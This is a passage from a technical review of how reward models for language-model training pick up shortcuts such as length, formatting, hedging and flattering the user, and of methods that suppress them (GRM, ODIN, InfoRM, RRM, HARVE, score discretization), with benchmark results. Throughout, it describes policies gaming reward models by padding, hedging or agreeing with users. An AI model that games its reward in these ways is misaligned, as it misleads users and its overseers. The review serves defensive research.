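- GPT-5 describes each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. A smaller model then uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its actual values.
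- A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the annotators' choices, with the difference in length held constant.

Only the last step uses the annotators' choices. But the 32 features come from the dataset's responses, so they can include any quirk that often distinguishes two responses.

A regression on these features had an average AUC of 0.672 across seven datasets. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case in which the first response won than to a random case in which it lost, so 0.5 is chance. A preference model with a 3-billion-parameter backbone reached 0.766. The 32 features captured about two-thirds of that model's advantage over chance, and 84% of the advantage of the full embeddings. These figures exclude mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether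 an answer is right. A preference model limited to such features would therefore be unlikely to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Other work suggests that a short list of features can capture much of what people prefer. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the predictable preference in each of six datasets. In a test for *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, 50 people explained choices between responses using 21 categories of reasons, and picked "other" only 8.35% of the time. But people may accept a plausible reason that had little to do with their decision, so this result doesn't show that the categories would predict over 90% of choices.

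### A preference model built on sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a complete preference model, SARM, on features of this kind. They trained a sparse autoencoder on internal vectors from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, taken at the ends of sentences in ordinary web text. They then discarded the layers above that point and scored each response with

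r(x, y) = Σ w_i·z_i.

The version with the 8-billion-parameter backbone has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for any given response. Training on about 80,000 comparisons fitted the weights w_i and adjusted the backbone's remaining layers, but left W_enc fixed.

The SARM version that uses half of the 8-billion-parameter model has about 4.3 billion parameters, including the encoder. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2. Most of its lead came from the "ties" domain (79.6 against 71.7), and it was behind on factuality and safety. The best model in the 2025 table scored 84.1. SARM versions built on a 3-billion-parameter backbone scored 62.5 and 64.2, below all the ordinary 8-billion-parameter models in the comparison.

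To test whether the sparse features help, Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and the score fell to 68.4. This shows that pretraining matters when the model includes such a layer. Training the same shortened backbone with an ordinary scoring layer would be more informative, because it would show whether the sparse features are better than none.

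SARM's features are a weak prior because there are nearly as many features as comparisons, and because training can change what the features respond to. The layers below the encoder keep learning. If a dataset rewards long answers, those layers can learn to activate a feature for long answers even if it originally represented something else. SARM's main benefit is that developers can inspect its features after training.

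### Readable features can be shortcuts

A feature with a clear description may still not belong in the score. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature as ethical considerations. One passage that activates it warns against asking for sensitive information by email, but another is the stock phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A policy might therefore raise its score by ending every answer politely.

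*SparseRM* (2025) describes another preference model built on sparse features. It lists the ten features that best separated true from false answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Only four were directly about whether a statement is correct. Another detects joking and pranks, which may well accompany false answers in this dataset but are of little use for judging truth in general.

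*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* shows where such features can come from. It studied an older preference model with 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. Web addresses lowered the model's scores, while "Thank you. No problem!" raised them, as did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong. A reader counted how often web addresses appeared in the training data. In 940 pairs, only the rejected response contained one, and in 199 pairs, only the preferred response did. Penalising web addresses gives the right answer in 83% of these pairs, so learning this rule helps a model fit them, but the rule would work badly when a user asks for sources.

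The features that Movva and colleagues found vary widely between datasets. On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. Reddit users preferred anecdotes and encouragement to practical guidance by 10 points. Movva and colleagues point out that these are correlations, and that a preference model can learn a feature whether or not that feature caused the annotators' choices.

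A check that flags features whose effects disappear in other datasets can miss shortcuts. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly three datasets encourage certain traits, on a scale where zero means no effect. Bold and italic text scored 0.17, 0.08 and 0.01, so the check would flag it. Verbosity scored 0.34, 0.16 and 0.26, so it would pass, although length is the best-known shortcut. The check could also flag a legitimate feature, because people who use a chatbot for different purposes may have good reasons to want different things.

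Three machine-learning researchers examined 47 of the predictive features that Movva and colleagues found. They rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful for understanding the data. These ratings are evidence that people can understand the features, but deciding which ones should count is a separate judgement that can't be made from the preference data.

### Changing a feature's weight

In a linear model, a developer can remove a feature's direct effect by setting its weight to zero, but the result depends on whether this happens before or after fitting. Suppose a model has weights of 0.5 on formatting and 0.3 on detail, and responses with one more unit of detail usually have 0.6 more units of formatting. If the developer deletes formatting and fits the model again, the weight on detail rises to about 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, because it now includes some of the effect of formatting. If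 the developer keeps formatting in the regression and sets its weight to zero only when scoring, the weight on detail stays at 0.3. For the same reason, it is better to include length in the regression and drop it afterwards than to leave it out.

One property can also be spread over several sparse features. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, removing the feature for "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. But removing the five most important features for web addresses didn't fully undo the penalty for including them, and removing three features for "you're right" and similar phrases didn't fully undo the bonus for using them.

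Zhang and colleagues tested the opposite change. They chose the SARM feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. As intended, the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while scores for all other responses hardly moved. They show this with the distribution of scores, but don't say whether more pairs were ranked correctly.

Movva and colleagues report the clearest gain, which came from changing the data rather than a weight. They used the feature for refusals to find LMArena comparisons in which users had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, and relabelled them. This improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance. The benchmark tests preference models, so this result doesn't measure how a policy trained on the corrected data would behave.

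In these cases, the researchers decided that the model should reward safety more, or that users were wrong to dislike certain refusals. The method did not identify the shortcut in any of them. Readable features make such decisions easier to apply than the single score of an ordinary preference model does.

### Rules and rubrics

Developers can also write the features as rules, as Mu and colleagues at OpenAI did for safety training in 2024. In their method, a language model checks narrow statements about a response, such as "it contains an apology" or "it judges the user", and a weighted sum of the answers becomes part of the reward. Verhoeven and colleagues included 16 such features in their study of memorisation. Compliance with the request affected how reliably preference models ranked a pair, but most of the other features made little difference. Rules can therefore add information that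 preference models wouldn't learn from comparisons.

Rules can also come from the comparisons themselves. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles. If the annotators liked long answers, the list may include a principle that favors length, so Findeis and colleagues suggest using it to look for undesirable biases. Someone has to read the principles before using them as rules, or they will bring back shortcuts such as favoring longer answers.

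Rubrics go further and use separate criteria for each task. For a medical question, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the right treatment, 3 for mentioning a side effect, and −4 for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that a language model judges to meet the first two criteria but not the third gets 8 points. The rubric fixes the features, their direction and their weights in advance, so nothing is fitted to human comparisons. This makes it the strongest prior of the methods here. It can't overfit a preference dataset, but it also doesn't use one to correct missing or badly weighted criteria.

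Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges can prefer the trained policy when they use the rubric and the original policy when they don't. Writing a new rubric for each question may not prevent this, because the rubrics can share a gap. A policy trained on thousands of questions can't easily exploit a gap that occurs in only one of them, but if nearly all rubrics reward additions and few penalise false or irrelevant ones, it scores higher by adding more to every answer.

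The table compares how much each method settles before it fits any comparisons.

| Method | Settled beforehand | Fitted to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | Criteria, directions and weights | Nothing |
| Hand-made list | 14 features | 14 weights |
| Bravansky and colleagues | Up to 50 proposed features | One weight per feature |
| Movva and colleagues | 32 learned features | One weight per feature, and one for length |
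| ArmoRM | 19 attributes and their directions, apart from verbosity | A gate with about 6.3 million weights |
| SARM | The encoder for 65,536 features | 65,536 weights and half of the backbone |

### Features shared across people

All the methods so far give everyone the same score for the same response. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a single score has to disappoint nearly half of them. Training a separate preference model for each person would take far more ratings than anyone will give. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, assume instead that people care about the same features but weight them differently. The score for person h is

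r_h(x, y) = Σ w_j(h)·φ_j(x, y).

The model learns the features φ_j from many raters' comparisons and then keeps them fixed. For a new person, it only has to learn the weights w_j(h).

This assumption helps a lot when ratings are few. An ordinary scoring layer might have 4,096 weights, and 32 comparisons give information about at most 32 directions among them. With eight shared features, the same 32 comparisons can be enough to estimate all eight weights, though not precisely. By the earlier formula for regression on named features, the variance of a predicted score difference would be about 4 × 8/32 = 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 1 point. That is still large, but developers could reduce it with a further prior that pulls each person's weights towards the average person's.

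Barreto and colleagues also derive how the number of raters affects learning. Suppose m people each give n comparisons. Apart from smaller terms, their limit on the gap between a model's training loss and its true loss is proportional to

√( W/(mn) + B/m ),

where W is the variance of the loss within one person's comparisons, averaged over people, and B is the variance between people's average losses. More comparisons from the same people reduce only the first term. If W and B are equal, 10,000 comparisons from 100 people give a limit about seven times as large as 10,000 comparisons from 10,000 people. Learning individual weights presumably requires more than one comparison from each person, so the best design in practice lies somewhere in between.

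In their experiments with language models, the advantage over a single shared score grew with the number of raters and with how much the raters disagreed. The approach also compared well with other ways of adapting to a person, including giving a language model examples of that person's choices. Their analysis implies that when people agree, the more flexible model can need more data to do as well as a single shared score.

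These shared features have no names, unlike ArmoRM's attributes, and they are learned from the same comparisons as an ordinary preference model's score. If most raters favour long answers, length can become part of a shared feature, and a new person's few ratings may not be enough to remove it. Movva and colleagues combined personal weights with readable features, which improved predictions for individual annotators from a few examples each. With readable features, developers can let people adjust some, such as a preference for paragraphs over bullet points, and keep others the same for everyone, such as whether an answer agrees with the user's politics.

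## Training penalties and data changes that suppress shortcuts

A score built from named features can reward only those features. Developers can instead keep an ordinary preference model, which can use anything in the text, and discourage it from relying on shortcuts. They can add a penalty to the training loss, add comparisons in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or correct the scores after training. These methods all depend on an assumption about what the model should ignore or keep. Researchers introduced several of them in 2024 and tested them on models that are small by today's standards.

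### Preserving what the backbone knows

Fine-tuning can damage a backbone. The new scoring layer starts with random weights, so its early errors can distort the internal vectors that the backbone learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the layer that predicts the next word. Their preference model, GRM, has two output layers on the same internal vectors, and training minimises

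(1 − α)·L_pref + α·L_text.

L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. L_text is −log σ( β·log π(y⁺|x) ), where π(y⁺|x) is the probability that the next-word layer gives to the preferred response. The assumption is that internal vectors that are still good for writing responses are also better for judging unfamiliar responses.

Yang and colleagues set α to 0.01 and β to 0.1. The text loss has more influence than one might expect from such small values. If a long response has a log-probability of −200, L_text is about 20 and adds 0.2 to the total, while a preference model that guesses at random has an L_pref of 0.69. For responses this improbable, L_text is almost equal to β times the ordinary next-word loss.

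The table gives accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone. The held-out pairs come from the same collection as the training data, while HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain other kinds of prompts and responses. The ensemble averages three models trained with different seeds.

| Training comparisons | Preference model | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
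| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |

GRM helped most on HHH-Alignment. With 8,000 comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning did worse on that test than leaving the backbone frozen, which supports the idea that fine-tuning on little data does damage. The scores are noisy, though. Yang and colleagues also tried the plain next-word loss with α = 0.001, which should be almost the same method, but with 40,000 comparisons it scored 80.7% on HHH-Alignment instead of 78.7%.

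The gain also appeared in a larger test. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one of the largest open preference datasets scored 87.0 on the first version of RewardBench, against 84.7 for an ordinary preference model with the same backbone and data. Most of the gain was in reasoning (92.3 versus 86.4).

Yang and colleagues also tested the method with a gold model, training each preference model on 20,000 comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral backbone and best-of-n sampling up to n = 405, GRM raised the gold score by about 1.5 points and the ordinary model raised it by about 0.5. In PPO without a KL penalty, the gold score soon fell with the ordinary model but kept rising with GRM. However, the gold model was also a fine-tuned Mistral model, so a penalty that preserves Mistral's features could make a preference model agree more with the gold model without making it agree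 more with people. GRM also had an advantage with a Gemma backbone, where this explanation doesn't apply, but it was smaller.

Training needs an extra output layer, but scoring takes no more compute than before. The main risk is that the penalty preserves a backbone's faults along with its knowledge. Llama and Gemma models rank values differently before any preference training, and the text loss would not reduce that difference.

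### Removing length from the score

*ODIN* (2024) describes a method that targets one named shortcut, length. The preference model has two linear scoring layers on the same internal vector, one for quality and one for length. Write r_Q and r_L for their outputs and L for the number of tokens (words or word pieces) in a response. The sum r_Q + r_L has to predict the annotators' choices, and the loss includes an extra term,

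λ·( |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L) ),

where ρ is the correlation across a training batch. This pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards 1. Another penalty keeps the two layers' weight vectors at right angles. After training, developers discard the length layer and use r_Q alone.

In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 22,000 comparisons, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy only fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Always choosing the longer response would have been right 66% of the time. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people had preferred the longer response, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had preferred the shorter one.

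As with ArmoRM's length correction, some of the accuracy lost on the longer responses probably comes from answers that were better because they contained more useful detail. The method can't distinguish that detail from padding because the loss includes only the number of tokens.

The accuracy figures also imply that a preference for length remained. The ordinary model picked the longer response in about 78% of pairs and the corrected model in about 73%, while people did so in 66%. The preference can remain because the correlation compares responses to different prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 0 and 1, while two answers to another have 300 and 400 words and score −0.5 and 0.5. Across all four, score and length have no correlation, but the longer answer wins both times. The Bradley–Terry loss allows this because shifting all the scores for one prompt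 by the same amount doesn't change the loss. Measuring length relative to the other responses to the same prompt would fix this problem.

The method still improved policies. The researchers trained many policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms and had GPT-4 compare their responses with those of the starting policy. At every average length from 210 tokens upwards, the best policies trained with r_Q did better than the best ones trained with an ordinary score, even though the ordinary score received more tuning and, in some runs, a direct penalty on length. In a small study with eight students and policies matched for length, participants also preferred the responses of policies trained with r_Q.

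### Limiting the information that reaches the score

A more general assumption is that good reasons for a preference are simpler to describe than the accidents of a dataset. *InfoRM* (2024) applies a technique called the information bottleneck, which restricts how much a preference model can pass from the text to the score. An encoder turns the response into a short code s with random noise added, and a small network g scores the code. In the form that *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives, training minimises the average of

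−log σ( g(s⁺) − g(s⁻) ) + β·( KL⁺ + KL⁻ ),

where KL⁺ and KL⁻ measure how far the code's distribution for each response is from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the text.

If the fixed distribution is a standard Gaussian, the penalty for an entry of the code with mean m and variance v is ½(m² + v − 1 − log v) nats. This is zero for an entry with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which carries no information, and 2.7 nats for an entry with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1. Training therefore keeps information only if it lowers the preference loss by more than β times the penalty it adds.

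The bottleneck should work well against quirks that help with only a few comparisons, but less well against a strong shortcut such as length. Length takes only one number to encode, and the longer response won two-thirds of the time in the dataset used for *ODIN*, so it is the kind of information that a bottleneck keeps. A useful but complicated reason for preferring a response, such as whether each step of an argument follows, takes more information to encode, and a large β could remove it before it removes length. *InfoRM* also proposes using the compressed codes to detect overoptimisation.

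### Adding comparisons that break a shortcut

Developers can also change the data instead of the loss. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) assume that a real reason for preferring a response depends on the prompt, while a shortcut such as length or bold text depends only on the responses. They therefore combine each prompt with responses written for other prompts.

For each comparison, the method draws two others at random and combines the original prompt with all six responses. It labels both of the prompt's own responses, including the one an annotator rejected, as better than any response written for another prompt. It labels any two responses written for other prompts as a tie. Each original comparison can produce eight new pairs with a winner and six ties, without new human labels.

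The ties cause much of the reduction in length bias. Suppose the longer response won 80% of the original comparisons. A model that judged by length alone would give the longer response an advantage of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. Once the model has learned relevance, the eight pairs that mix relevant and irrelevant responses have little influence on the weight for length, so that weight depends mainly on the original comparison and the six ties, in which each response counts as winning half the time. The longer response now wins (0.8 + 6 × 0.5)/7, or 54%, of these comparisons, and its advantage falls to 0.17 points.

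Liu, Xiong and colleagues claim that training on the added pairs removes the effect of shortcuts entirely. In this calculation, the effect becomes small but not zero. A flexible model could keep more of it by using length only when both responses fit the prompt, as nearly all responses do in best-of-n sampling.

The assumption can also be wrong in two ways. Insults and false statements are usually bad whatever the prompt, but training on the ties teaches the model to ignore them when comparing two irrelevant responses. Some shortcuts also depend on the prompt, and the added pairs offer less protection against these. For example, the preference model that Wang and colleagues searched for biases rewarded lists in how-to guides but hardly at all in general.

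With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, reported accuracy on the first RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The researchers also trained policies with DPO using each preference model, and the policies' length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Their preference model reads both responses together and chooses one, so these results may not carry over fully to models that score each response separately.

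For a known shortcut, developers can write counterfactual pairs, in which the two responses differ in a single feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues added such pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, their 2025 study of flattery, padding and vagueness. Adding too many pairs can create the opposite bias. If the longer response won 800 of 1,000 comparisons, adding 600 in which a padded answer loses would make length alone useless for predicting the winner. Adding 2,000 would make the shorter response the winner in 73% of the data, and the model could learn to penalise length. This may have happened to the newer preference models that marked down long correct answers in tests by Fein and colleagues.

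### Editing the scoring layer

Changing the data means training again whenever someone discovers another shortcut. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the scoring layer of a finished preference model instead. They collect pairs of a good response and a "hacked" version with one specific fault, and keep those in which the model prefers the hacked version. For each kind of fault, they average the difference between the two internal vectors, which gives a direction from good to hacked responses. If w is the scoring layer's weight vector and P projects a vector onto the space spanned by these directions, the new weights are

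w − α·P·w.

With α = 1, the score ignores these directions. For the pairs used to find a direction, the edit multiplies the average score gap between hacked and good responses by (1 − α), so the two tie on average at α = 1, and the good responses score higher on average only if α is greater than 1. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values from 1.10 to 2.50 for their eight models. The edited models therefore penalise the features they used to reward, which could cause harm when a feature is appropriate. For example, one of the faults is removing caveats, but some confident answers don't need any.

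To test the method, the researchers built RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs in 13 categories. Lawyers helped write answers about law and compliance, and GPT-5-mini rewrote them to introduce a fault while keeping the length and structure. Another 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark. For each preference model, they edited out its three or four worst legal categories. The table shows how often the models preferred the good response, averaged over the eight models. The fine-tuned models trained on five ordinary comparisons for each pair from the benchmark's training set.

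| Categories | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted by the edit | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| All others | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |

The edit performed far better than fine-tuning did on the targeted categories and slightly worse on the rest. According to the paper's text, the other categories improved for all eight models, but the results table shows a small decline for three.

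The 86.2% figure may be somewhat inflated. GPT-5-mini rewrote responses for both the training and test pairs, so a direction from good to hacked responses can include its style as well as the fault. Verhoeven and colleagues found that preference models readily pick up on which language model wrote a response. The training set is also small, with about 20 pairs per legal category before the researchers discard those the model already ranks correctly.

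The edit takes almost no compute, and scoring takes the same compute as before. But the edit can reduce accuracy elsewhere. For a GRM model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on the mathematics questions in RM-Bench, another benchmark, fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, although the model's average over all RM-Bench subjects rose. Liu, Bo and colleagues took RM-Bench results into account when choosing α, so the RM-Bench averages aren't an independent check. They also didn't train a policy against any of the edited models.

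### Rounding scores into groups

Preference models give different scores to equally good answers, and a policy can learn whatever features cause the differences. When the question was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one Skywork model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles. Jack Sock, who didn't win one, got −18.8, higher than Farah. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by treating small differences in score as ties.

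The method scores each response four times, each time randomly switching off 2% of the network's units, to estimate the noise in the score. Assuming this noise is Gaussian, it then calculates the probability that two responses' scores are within Δ of each other. Responses go into the same group if this probability is above a threshold for every pair in the group. The policy's reward for a response is the rank of its group instead of the original score.

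For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 points and the threshold is 80%. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, responses up to about 7.6 points apart can share a group. More noise makes ties less likely, though one would expect the opposite, since a noisy difference is weaker evidence that one response is better. With a standard deviation of 4, the limit falls to 5.2 points, and above a standard deviation of 5.5, even two responses with identical scores go into different groups. The grouping probably depends mostly on the fixed width Δ, which would fit the finding that taking more than four samples didn't improve results.

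The method assumes that shortcuts change scores less than real differences in quality do. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where this always holds, the right thresholds separate good from bad responses perfectly and treat equally good ones as ties. Their Wimbledon example violates this assumption because a wrong answer outscores a correct one.

Where the assumption holds, rounding can stop a policy from drifting. A policy can learn to hedge a little more at each step if slightly more hedging earns a slightly higher reward. When rounding puts those responses in the same group, they get the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn to prefer the more hedged ones. In a controlled test, 20% of a preference model's training pairs rewarded hedging words such as "possibly", and the rest rewarded following instructions. A policy trained on the raw scores improved at first,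 then filled its answers with hedges and followed instructions less well. A policy trained on the grouped scores hedged less and kept following instructions.

The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with four public preference models, at two strengths of the KL penalty. Of 24 comparisons on instruction following and mathematics, grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10, and they count the other 14 as no worse. In one of those 14, with the newer Skywork model and the stronger penalty, the average on harder mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs collapsed. The difference was not significant, but only because the collapse made the standard deviation so large.

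Grouping increased average training time by 15%. It also discards real distinctions. In the "ties" domain of RewardBench 2, the share of prompts on which every right answer scored above every wrong one fell from 99.0% to 74.5% for the older Skywork model and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM.

### Shortcuts that nobody named

The length layer works only on shortcuts that developers can measure, and editing the scoring layer requires examples of the shortcut. The text loss, the bottleneck, the pairs from other prompts and the grouping of scores require neither measurements nor examples, so in principle they could suppress shortcuts that nobody has noticed. No experiment compares all of these methods on unnoticed shortcuts, but RewardHackBench provides some evidence.

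The 3-billion-parameter GRM model was poor at detecting several kinds of fault. When the hacked response differed by leaving out appropriate caveats, the model preferred the good response only 21% of the time. A Skywork model of the same size, also built on Llama 3.2, did so 76% of the time. The two models had different training data, so the text loss may not explain the gap. But preserving the backbone's knowledge didn't prevent the bias towards confident answers that Fein and colleagues found in all five of their preference models.

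Edits aimed at known faults had mixed effects on other faults. Accuracy on the benchmark's off-topic responses, in which the hacked version answers a related but different question, rose from 66.8% to 72.5% on average, even though none of the directions came from these responses. Accuracy on responses whose polished style hides an error fell from 79.8% to 78.7%. So removing one shortcut can help with a similar one, but developers can't rely on this.

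A developer who knows which fault a model rewards will probably gain most from a targeted method. The 24-point improvement on the edited categories is much larger than the gains from the text loss on most tests. The evidence only weakly favours general methods for unknown faults, because tests of these methods mostly measure overall accuracy and rarely show which shortcuts the methods removed.

### Tests against ensembles

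Yang and colleagues make the most direct comparison with ensembles. This table gives scores on the first RewardBench for the ordinary models, ensembles of three, and GRM with its default scoring layer.

| Backbone | Training comparisons | Ordinary | Ensemble of three | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 40,000 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 66.8 |
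| Mistral, 7 billion | 400,000 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 40,000 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 78.4 |

With 400,000 comparisons, GRM and the ensemble were close, though the ensemble needed three times as much compute for scoring. With 40,000 comparisons and the larger backbone, GRM was 9 points ahead. Averaging three models with different random scoring layers should have removed any damage that differed from run to run. But the ensemble gained only about 1 point, which suggests that the three members shared most of their errors.

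In the gold-model experiments, ensembles also reduced overoptimisation, especially when they used the lowest score among their members, but GRM reached higher gold scores. The ensembles had only three members, all with the same backbone, so a larger or more varied one might match GRM.

Viswanathan and colleagues also report that an ensemble did no better than raw scores on the "ties" domain. But their ensemble averaged four scores from one model, with different units switched off each time, so the result is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained models. None of these experiments combined the two approaches, for example by averaging several models trained with the text loss. The combination would be worth testing because the penalty could reduce errors that the models share, and averaging could reduce the rest.
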